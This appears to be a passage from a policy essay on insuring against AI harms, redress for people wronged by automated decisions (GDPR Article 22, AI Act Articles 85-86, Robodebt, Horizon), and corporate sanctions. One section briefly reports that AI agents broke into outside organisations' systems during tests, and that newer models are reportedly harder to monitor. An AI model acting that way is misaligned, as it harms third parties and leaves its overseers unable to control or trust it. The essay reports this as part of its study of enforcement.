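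The analogy with nuclear insurance has some weak points. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so even if five of them had to contribute $10 billion each, the fund would have $50 billion for a catastrophe that might cost a trillion. A serious accident could also wreck investors' confidence in all five at the moment they had to pay. Nuclear operators mostly don't compete for the same customers and can share safety information fairly freely, while AI developers guard theirs. And a reactor needs a government licence before it can operate, so its insurers were never the main check on its safety.

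A liability cap would be the most dangerous part to copy. A developer would gain nothing financially from reducing the damage from a catastrophe beyond the cap, so the law itself would recreate the judgment-proof problem. A government that offers a backstop could instead charge each developer a fee that rises with its estimated risk. The estimates would be rough, but in the table even a crude inspection did better than a flat premium.

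### What a refusal to insure shows

Insurers' retreat from AI is better evidence that they don't know how dangerous the technology is than that they think it is too dangerous, although newspapers sometimes treat it as the latter. They are adding exclusions after very few claims, so they can't be reacting to heavy losses. An insurer that believed a product had exactly a 10% chance of causing a $100 million loss could sell cover for a little over $10 million. An insurer is more likely to refuse cover if the chance might be anywhere between 0.1% and 30%, or if the same flaw could affect all of its customers.

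An exclusion that applies to every customer also gives no information about any one of them. American home insurance almost always excludes nuclear accidents, so a homeowner can't tell from the exclusion whether a nearby reactor is well run.

An insurer's refusal to cover an AI developer would be more worrying if the insurer covered most other developers and had inspected this one before refusing. The public would seldom hear about such a refusal, because neither side has a reason to announce it. Legislators could require developers of the most capable models to disclose these refusals, much as publicly traded companies must disclose a change of auditor.

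## How people harmed by AI get redress

A solvent or insured company can compensate the people it harms, but only if they manage to claim. Suppose Aoife, an electrician in Dublin, asks her bank for a €12,000 loan to buy a van. The bank's AI system confuses her with a woman of the same name who never repaid her debts, and the bank turns her down. She applies to another lender and, while waiting for its answer, loses a job that would have earned her €2,000. The new loan then costs her €1,500 more in interest than her bank's would have.

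### From a wrong decision to a repair

Aoife first has to learn that the bank used AI. Its letter says only that she doesn't meet its lending criteria, and many people would not ask further. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges companies to tell people about important decisions that they fully automate. From December 2027, the AI Act will extend this duty to decisions in which a high-risk system only assists.

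A person harmed by an AI system's decision needs an explanation that lets her spot the mistake. If she was refused a loan, for example, "Your score was too low" doesn't help, but a list of the debts the system attributed to her would.

Next, Aoife has to get the decision corrected. She can insist that the bank correct false data about her, but the bank still doesn't have to lend to her. The agency that supplied the data may also still list the other woman's debts under Aoife's name, where the next lender will find them.

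To claim money, she must prove her loss. A breach of the GDPR isn't enough, although distress can count as harm. She can use the two loan offers to prove the extra €1,500 if she can also show that the bank would have lent to her without the error. The lost job is harder to prove, because her customer might have chosen someone else anyway.

She then has to get the bank to pay. A lawyer could easily cost more than the €3,500 she lost, and a smaller lender might be insolvent. Even if she gets her money, the bank may never fix the fault, and its system may go on confusing people who share a name.

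If 80% of the victims who reach each of the five stages up to payment get through it, only 33% of victims are paid. In the earlier example of strict liability, a company skipped worthwhile testing if fewer than two-thirds of claims succeeded. For two-thirds of victims to be paid here, about 92% of those who reach each stage would have to get through it.

### When no human makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan can count. According to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, a company may still automate such a decision if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or a law authorises it. If the company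 relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

The main limit on Article 22 is the word "solely". A bank could try to avoid the article by having an employee approve every refusal, so a court has to examine what that employee actually does. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the company for deactivating their accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Three of them established that the decisions were solely automated, because Uber had not heard their side and could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

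A lender also can't avoid responsibility by buying the score from someone else. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

The same court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. The court held that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025)). A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see (Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided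 to data subjects* (2025)). This is a sensible compromise, but the ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court first found that the customer should have received more information, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract.

The European Commission has proposed loosening these rules. A company could then argue that a contract made automation necessary even if a human could have made the decision as well. It could also resist a worker's request for her data on the grounds that she wanted it for an employment dispute. Turki reports that a European Trade Union Institute study applied the proposals to past cases and concluded that they would have strengthened Uber's position. The institute is hardly neutral, but drivers would clearly have more trouble getting evidence that only Uber holds.

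The change to Article 22 may not be adopted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that national governments seemed to have dropped the change from their draft. The governments settled their position in October, but the European Parliament still had to agree on its own position (White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Britain has already replaced Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

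### Explanations and complaints under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that people make with the help of AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer rejected Aoife's application after reading an AI system's assessment, Article 86 could entitle her to an explanation even though a human made the decision.

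The right under Article 86 covers only listed high-risk uses, such as credit, hiring and public benefits, and excludes critical infrastructure. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't apply where other EU law already gives her the same right, and other laws can restrict it. Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a different decision or to compensation.

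It is also unclear when the right begins. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify these systems as high-risk do not start until 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A bank could argue that it owes no explanations before then.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. Complainants don't have to be victims, so charities and competitors can complain too. But the authority only has to take the complaint "into account" in its work (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*). The Act doesn't require the authority to rule on the complaint, nor does it empower it to award compensation. Complainants may also not know whom to contact. In April 2026, eight months after the deadline for appointing authorities,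 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisional.

The two articles could work better together. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, proposes that people first ask for an explanation and then use it to support a complaint. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain. Unprompted explanations would help most at the first stage, because people who don't know a company used AI won't ask about it.

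### Choosing a route

| Route | Cost to the victim | Speed | What she has to show | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | None | Days or weeks | Usually only that the decision was wrong | Slight, unless the company looks for similar cases |
| Ombudsman | None | Months | Less than in court, since the ombudsman investigates | An order or recommendation to put her case right |
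| Regulator | None | Often years | Grounds for suspicion | Fines and orders that can protect everyone, but seldom money for her |
| Individual suit | Lawyers' fees, and perhaps the other side's | Usually years | A breach, a loss and the link between them | Damages, publicity and forced disclosure |
| Class action | Little at first, then a share of the award | Often many years | A breach that affected the whole group | Potentially a very large bill |
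| No-fault fund | Little or none | Months to years | An injury and its link to the product | Little, if every contributor pays the same |

Aoife should probably complain to the bank and then go to Ireland's financial ombudsman. That service is free and can order a company to pay up to €500,000, subject to an appeal to the High Court. She would have more reason to sue if the loss were much larger, or if she needed a court to force the bank to disclose evidence.

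If the same error cost 1,000 people €3,500 each, their combined claims would come to €3.5 million, enough to interest a law firm. But they would first have to find one another, which is difficult when only the bank knows who they are.

### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Horizon

The best-documented cases of mass redress for computer errors involve technology much simpler than modern AI. Robodebt did arithmetic, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a fairly basic risk-scoring model that helped officials choose which families to investigate. Horizon was faulty accounting software that the Japanese company Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office.

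| | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | Horizon (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 2015–2019 | About 2005–2019 | 1999–2015 |
| The error | Averaged people's yearly income to calculate debts | Officials treated small mistakes as fraud and demanded whole benefits back | Showed shortfalls in branch accounts that did not exist |
| People affected | About 433,000 | About 40,000 parents recognised as victims by early 2025 | More than 900 convicted; over 13,300 people compensated |
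| Sums paid | About A$751m in refunds and A$112m in compensation, with A$475m more due by the end of 2026 | About €1.2bn in basic payments alone by early 2025 | More than £1.7bn by October 2026 |

Robodebt spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, a flaw that payslips easily reveal. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 every fortnight, so she appears to have been working while on benefits. People in her position had to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

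A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped using the method, and because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other people couldn't learn from them. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a test case. The first class action settlement gave people an average of less than A$300 in compensation on top of their refunds. They got a better settlement after the Royal Commission revealed what officials had known.

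In the Netherlands, official checks on the tax authority failed for years. The national ombudsman reported in 2017 that the authority had treated more than 200 families unfairly and recommended compensation, but he couldn't compel it to pay. The country's highest administrative court upheld the authority's demands for full repayment until October 2019.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, shortly after promising every victim at least €30,000. A flat amount should have made payment quick because nobody had to calculate each loss, but officials still had to work out which of the more than 65,000 parents who applied were victims. Parents with larger losses then had to wait again for an individual assessment, often with incomplete files from the authority that had wronged them.

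English courts presumed that the Horizon computer system was working properly, and its victims had to argue otherwise. The Post Office prosecuted many of them itself, and it told some who reported errors that nobody else was having trouble. When 555 of them sued together, it fought the case until 2019 and then settled for £57.75 million. Legal costs and payments to the investors who had funded the case took most of that, leaving about £20,000 for each claimant.

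Later schemes had paid far more, £1.666 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The main one, for people who had covered false shortfalls with their own money, received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and 12,192 after that, so closing on its original deadline would have excluded five-sixths of them. Many of the later claimants came forward after a television drama about the scandal aired in January 2024.

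Ministers sped up that scheme by offering claimants a flat £75,000, and more than 9,300 have accepted. The Post Office also paid £120 million in top-ups to people who had already settled, which suggests that many of the early offers were too low.

Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, blames the slow and adversarial compensation process mainly on the Post Office's own approach, rather than on its lawyers alone. By the end of June, running the compensation schemes had cost £126.1 million in legal fees, not counting the claimants' own lawyers (*Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*, 2026). By late October, 87% of claims had settled, and people who were wrongly prosecuted had until the following summer to apply (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*, 2026).

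In all three countries, people had to disprove a computer-generated accusation using records that their accuser held. That could be even harder with a large AI model, because a victim may be unable to repeat its decision, whereas anyone can check an average.

### How a no-fault fund works

A no-fault fund pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988. Congress created it because lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market and it feared shortages. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella contributes $2.25.

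An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must begin. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For an injury outside the table, the claimant has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. Claimants never have to show that the vaccine was defective.

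In 1986 Congress capped the fund's payments for pain and suffering at $250,000, but it set no limit on medical costs. By 2025 the fund had paid about $5 billion to some 12,000 people, an average of roughly $400,000. Large awards for lifelong care raise that average. About half of recent claims concern shoulder injuries from badly placed injections, and these often settle for less than $100,000. Cases commonly take two years or more. The fund usually pays the lawyers even when a reasonable claim fails.

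A separate American programme covers COVID-19 vaccines. Claimants don't have to prove fault, but they do have to prove causation, and the programme demands stronger evidence of it. It also gives people only one year to claim and doesn't pay for lawyers. By 2025 it had compensated a few dozen of the roughly 14,000 people who had applied.

A compensation fund would work quite well for people who lose money when an AI agent pays the wrong account, because payment records show what happened. A fund could also help when nobody can trace an agent's owner. In Britain, motor insurers jointly pay for a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers, and AI companies could jointly pay for a similar one. The fund could pay the victim first and recover the money later if it identified the responsible company.

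Harms spread across a large group are harder to redress. Suppose 10,000 people from one ethnic group apply for jobs through an AI screening tool. Without bias, 1,000 would get jobs, but the tool's bias reduces this to 800. Nobody can tell which 200 of the 9,200 rejected applicants would otherwise have been hired. Each has only about a 2% chance of being one of them, so none can show that bias was more likely than not to blame. If a lost job costs someone $20,000, the tool has done $4 million of harm, but its makers may owe nothing.

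A fund could divide the $4 million among all 9,200 people, paying each about $435. If it recovered the money from the companies responsible, they would pay for the full harm. But the 200 real victims would get far too little, and the other 9,000 would be paid for a loss they didn't suffer. Someone would also have to detect the bias. Some harms have no identifiable victims, such as a general loss of trust in news because of AI-generated articles. In those cases, the money would be better spent repairing the damage.

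Another weakness of the vaccine tax is that manufacturers pay the same amount per disease however careful they are. An AI fund could instead charge companies according to their record of claims, though this would work only for harms common enough to produce a record.

### Repair that nobody forced

Suppose Aoife's bank discovers that its matching error has cost 1,000 people an average of €3,500 each. If it says nothing, perhaps 5% will work out what happened and win their claims, costing the bank €175,000. Telling everyone and compensating them in full would cost €3.5 million. A bank that cared only about profit wouldn't do this unless it expected silence to cost at least another €3.3 million in scandal or fines. Promptly telling and compensating victims is therefore good evidence that a company either cares about them or has a lot to lose by hiding the fault.

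The evidence is much weaker if 95% of the victims would have claimed successfully anyway, because the bank would then be volunteering only an extra €175,000. A settlement on the eve of a trial is even weaker evidence, because the company may simply have compared the cost of settling with what its lawyers expected it to lose in court.

Money also doesn't replace an apology. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001) that a past wrong that nobody has disowned continues to imply that the victim may be treated this way. An apology withdraws that implication. If the bank sends Aoife €3,500 without comment, she can't tell whether it regrets the error or regards compensating people like her as a routine expense.

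In *I Was Wrong* (2008), the philosopher Nick Smith says that a full apology includes an accurate account of what happened, an acceptance of blame, and a commitment to reform and redress. He is sceptical of apologies from organisations, partly because it may be unclear who is accepting the blame. This is a good reason for a named executive to explain which decision was wrong and what the company has changed.

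Fujitsu apologised for its part in the Horizon scandal and acknowledged in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation, but taxpayers have been paying. In 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

An apology can also do a company more harm than a denial. Peter Kim and colleagues tested this in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004) by showing people a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but less when she was accused of breaking them deliberately. So a developer whose assistant gave bad advice by mistake has a reason to apologise, while one that designed its assistant to favour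 advertisers may be tempted to deny doing so. An admission in the second case is more damaging to the developer and hence more informative.

Some legislatures protect apologies so that lawyers won't forbid them. Under a British law from 2006, an apology doesn't by itself count as an admission of negligence. Victims probably get more apologies as a result, but each one is weaker evidence that the company means it, because the company risks less by apologizing.

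### Paying for silence or permission

Compensation can make things worse if a company pays it in exchange for silence. When Character Technologies settled with families on confidential terms, other parents learned nothing from the settlement about what the company had known. Families may want privacy too, and some would get no settlement without confidentiality. But a term that stops a family from describing how a chatbot failed, rather than just keeping the amount private, can leave other children exposed to the same failure.

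A company may also come to treat compensation as the price of continuing a harmful practice. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. Companies may respond differently from parents, but a bank that compensates only the 5% of victims who claim pays very little to continue harming people. Even if it compensated every victim in full, they would not have agreed to the harm.

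Victims need the money, so refusing compensation would be a poor answer. It makes more sense to check whether the company fixes the fault after it pays. If Aoife's bank compensates her in March and its system confuses another pair of customers in the same way in September, the bank has probably decided that paying is cheaper than fixing the fault. A regulator can check this even when the settlement is secret, provided the bank has to report the fault and the date of the fix.

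## How sanctions deter corporate misconduct and what they reveal

If a regulator finds that Aoife's bank compensated her in March but was still confusing customers in September, the regulator needs a way to make leaving the fault in place cost the bank more than fixing it. Compensation may not do this because many victims never claim it, so governments also punish companies.

### When a penalty outweighs the gain

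In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare what they would gain from an offence with what they expect to lose. On this view, a sanction deters a company that cares only about profit if:

*chance of a sanction* × *penalty* > *gain*

Suppose an AI developer would save $30 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires, and a regulator has a 10% chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $300 million to deter the developer. But if the developer's turnover is $5 billion and the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, the fine can't exceed $150 million. The developer then expects to pay $15 million at most, so it skips the tests.

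The regulator could still deter the developer by raising the chance of catching it above 20%. But that means paying inspectors, whereas Becker pointed out that raising a fine costs a government almost nothing. His reasoning favours rare but enormous fines. A cap rules these out, and so does a company's inability to pay, a problem the law professor John Coffee called the "deterrence trap" in 1981.

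A cap based on turnover also rises with the size of the company rather than with what it gained. A company with ten times the turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion for the same $30 million saving, so it would run the tests.

Companies may also lose business when an offence becomes public. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found no such loss for polluters. The likely reason is that false accounts hurt investors, who can take their money elsewhere, while pollution mostly hurts people who don't do business with the polluter. Job applicants screened by an AI system are in a similar position to those people, so companies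 that harm them may have little to fear besides legal penalties.

### The main sanctions and who bears them

| Sanction | Who bears it | An AI case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Mainly shareholders, sometimes customers and staff | Clearview AI, Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million fine, which the company called unenforceable |
| Order to delete models or data | The company, and customers who use the model | Everalbum, United States, 2021 | Deletion of face recognition models built from users' photos |
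| Withdrawal of permission to operate | The company, its staff and its customers | Cruise, California, 2023 | Suspension of its driverless taxi permits |
| Personal liability | The manager | Rimar Capital, United States, 2024 | $250,000 penalty for its owner and a ban from the industry, with a right to reapply after five years |
| Criminal prosecution of the company | Mainly shareholders | Cruise, United States, 2024 | $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

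Clearview built a face recognition database from billions of photos copied from the internet. It has no office in the EU and says that EU law doesn't apply to it. France fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million for ignoring the order that came with the first fine. Fines have little effect on a company whose assets regulators can't reach. The Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

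Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The US Federal Trade Commission made the company delete the resulting models but did not fine it. Deletion takes away part of the gain, so it works even when nobody can calculate what the model was worth. This sanction suits a small model with one purpose. Deleting a model that thousands of businesses depend on would punish them too, and a regulator cannot retrieve weights that have already been published.

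Cruise's permit suspension and its criminal case had very different effects. In October 2023 one of the company's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had withheld information about the crash. The criminal case, over a false report to federal investigators, cost Cruise only $500,000. Its owner, General Motors, closed the taxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors blamed costs and competition, but the suspension had taken the whole fleet off the road.

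Rimar's owner and a director had lied to investors about an AI trading system. Nobody alleged that an AI system had hurt anyone.

### Fines and dates under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, prohibited practices such as social scoring carry the largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches of most other duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and misleading a national authority up to €7.5 million or 1%, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For smaller companies, the lower figure in each pair applies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000 for most breaches, even if the breach had saved it millions.

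Member states write the detailed rules on penalties and can add sanctions other than fines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "omnibus" law that amended the Act in July, recognises that penalties for some prohibited practices may be criminal. In that case, member states must make sure nobody is punished twice for the same conduct.

The omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for high-risk AI embedded in products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, as Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, explains. The law's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the bodies that would check compliance.

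It is reasonable not to fine companies for failing to meet standards that don't exist yet. But until December 2027, a company that sells a carelessly built hiring tool can't be fined under the high-risk rules, and only older laws on discrimination and data protection apply.

The omnibus added new rules, so it was not a general pause, as National Law Review points out. It made suppliers liable to fines if they fail to give the help that Article 25 requires when a customer turns their product into a high-risk system. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

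### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can fine their developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also demand documents, ask for access to source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

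Withdrawal could be a much stronger threat than a fine. If the developer with a $5 billion turnover earned a fifth of it in the EU, withdrawing all its models there would cost it $1 billion a year in sales, compared with a maximum fine of $150 million. But European companies that depended on the models would also suffer, so the developer might doubt that the Commission would go through with it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but Euractiv could not establish who had received the requests.

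In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

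On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened formal proceedings, although Bloomberg had reported that it might do so in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a defence, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The incidents don't fit that exception well, since neither company meant to test its agents on strangers' computers. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found the same weaknesses in models already on sale. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Act provides no penalty for carelessness before release,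 when a powerful model can already do damage.

The AI Office's chance of catching a breach also depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, adds that developers still partly decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and would make them disclose those choices. This would help, because inspectors can't easily challenge decisions they don't know about.

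### Whether a company can have values

A sanction can reveal a company's values only if the company has some. One view is that only humans value anything, and a company's "values" are a figure of speech for what its managers want.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can hold judgements that most of its members reject. Suppose three directors will release an AI model only if its testing was adequate and its safeguards work.

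| | Was the testing adequate? | Do the safeguards work? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and acts on the answers, it releases the model even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If it votes only on the last question, it doesn't release the model. The company's decision therefore depends on its procedure as well as its directors' opinions.

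List and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible for what it does if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the relevant evidence and can control which option it takes. A company with a board, records and a chain of command can meet these conditions.

Although the directors chose the procedure and could change it, dismissing Director A would leave it in place, and the next board could make the same mistake. List and Pettit accept that a group acts only through its members, but a company's procedures can keep producing the same priorities when those members change. It makes sense to call these priorities the company's values. They include what it pays bonuses for and who can stop a launch. A company can have values in this sense without having feelings, but it probably can't have the goodwill that Annette Baier thought trust required.

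### Volkswagen and the tobacco companies

Volkswagen advertised "clean diesel" cars in the United States, and in September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices ranked it the most sustainable carmaker in the world. That month, American regulators announced that its cars contained software that detected official emissions tests. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

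Volkswagen's cars met emissions rules only during regulators' tests, which is strong evidence that the people responsible cared about passing the tests and not about the pollution.

The head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that a couple of engineers were to blame for the company's emissions cheating. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and admitted that supervisors had known and that employees had destroyed documents. The scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion. Volkswagen spent three years under an outside monitor and has invested heavily in electric cars. That investment might reflect new values, but stricter emissions limits and competition from Tesla would have given even an unrepentant company reason to make it.

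The tobacco companies' deception lasted much longer. In 1954 they published a statement in hundreds of American newspapers calling people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had spent decades deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking. The deception outlasted most executives' careers, so a few dishonest individuals can't explain it. List and Pettit's account fits this case better than it fits Volkswagen's.

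Sanctions did not take away the tobacco companies' past profits. The government had asked for $280 billion of them, but an appeal court ruled that the law in the case allowed only remedies that prevented future violations. Judge Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, and their appeals delayed the first corrections in newspapers and on television until 2017.

### Whether penalties prevent repeat offences

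There is fairly good evidence that enforcement reduces routine offences by companies. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, found that after a state fined one American paper mill for water pollution, violations by mills across the state fell by about two-thirds over the next year. Most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined, whose managers had apparently learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines.

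Safety inspections can reduce injuries even when fines are small. California chose some workplaces for inspection at random, so David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson could compare them with similar workplaces it had not chosen. Their paper, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4%.

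The evidence is weaker for serious corporate crime. Sally Simpson and Christopher Koper followed 38 companies charged with antitrust offences in *Deterring Corporate Crime* (1992) and found only limited signs that punishment stopped them from offending again. A review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, *What Works?* (2016), concluded that no single measure consistently had much effect and that combinations of inspections, penalties and advice worked best.

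In 2021 the US Justice Department said that 10% to 20% of its major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. A settlement therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will reform. But the figure doesn't prove that penalties fail, because a bank with 200,000 employees has many chances to offend, and prosecutors watch former offenders closely.

AI enforcement may resemble enforcement against paper mills where breaches are common and easy to measure, such as a company's failure to tell users they are talking to a chatbot. A developer's decision to cut corners on a new model is rarer and harder to detect, so there is less reason to expect a fine to prevent the next one.

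### When the company pays and its managers don't

Like the parents in the Haifa day-care centres, a company may treat a fine as a price, and it can also pass that price on to its customers. When the tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to pay American states about $206 billion over 25 years, the largest immediately raised prices by about 45 cents a pack. Smokers paid much of the settlement, though higher prices also led some to smoke less.

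A regulator can address the first problem by taking away the whole gain from the misconduct and adding a penalty that rises sharply with each repeat offence. The power to withdraw a permit also helps, because a company can't budget for a sanction that might close the business.

The part of a fine that the company doesn't pass on falls mainly on shareholders, most of whom knew nothing about the offence. They received the profits, though, and the prospect of fines gives them a reason to choose better directors. But shareholders who sold before the scandal keep their gains, and someone with a few shares in a pension fund has no real influence over a company's software.

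The managers who made the decision may lose very little. In 2021 four former Volkswagen group executives and their insurers agreed to pay the company €288 million, of which the insurers' share was about €270 million. The total was less than 1% of what the scandal had cost the company. Germany's highest civil court later voided the shareholders' approval of the two main settlements. Criminal courts have been harsher. An American judge sentenced one Volkswagen manager to seven years in prison, and in 2025 a German court convicted four more and gave two of them prison terms that were not suspended.

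Convictions like these require proof of what each person knew, which is hard to get in a large company. Britain has a rule for banks that is easier to apply. Each bank must name a senior manager for each important activity, and regulators can penalise that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A similar rule could require an AI developer to name the executive responsible for keeping its models contained during tests.

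Such a rule may lead careful people to refuse the job, or a company to appoint someone with the title but no power to stop a launch. It also achieves little if the company or its insurer can reimburse the fine. Legislators can forbid such reimbursement and require that the named person be able to halt the activity.

### Getting people to report misconduct

Heavy penalties can also encourage concealment. The law professor Jennifer Arlen showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company that investigates its own staff may increase its expected penalties by creating evidence that prosecutors can use.

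Suppose the developer in the first example finds out that its staff skipped the required tests, and that the penalty is $300 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $30 million, so the developer will report itself only if the penalty for doing so is lower than that. But skipping the tests saved it $30 million, so a discount large enough to make it report would leave it ahead and remove the deterrent.

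If employees can report the breach safely, and this raises the chance of discovery to 40%, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $120 million. The regulator can then charge $100 million for a breach that the developer reports itself, and the developer will still prefer to report it and will regret having skipped the tests. So credit for self-reporting works much better when a whistleblower might report the breach first.

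Cartel enforcement offers some evidence of deterrence. Since 1993 the United States has automatically given immunity to the first member that reports a cartel before an investigation begins. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that discoveries of cartels rose soon afterwards and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the policy exposed existing cartels and discouraged new ones. A single AI company has no co-conspirators that could report it, so reports have to come from its employees.

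Employees are more likely to report misconduct if doing so doesn't ruin them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined large American frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Managers may still retaliate. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter.

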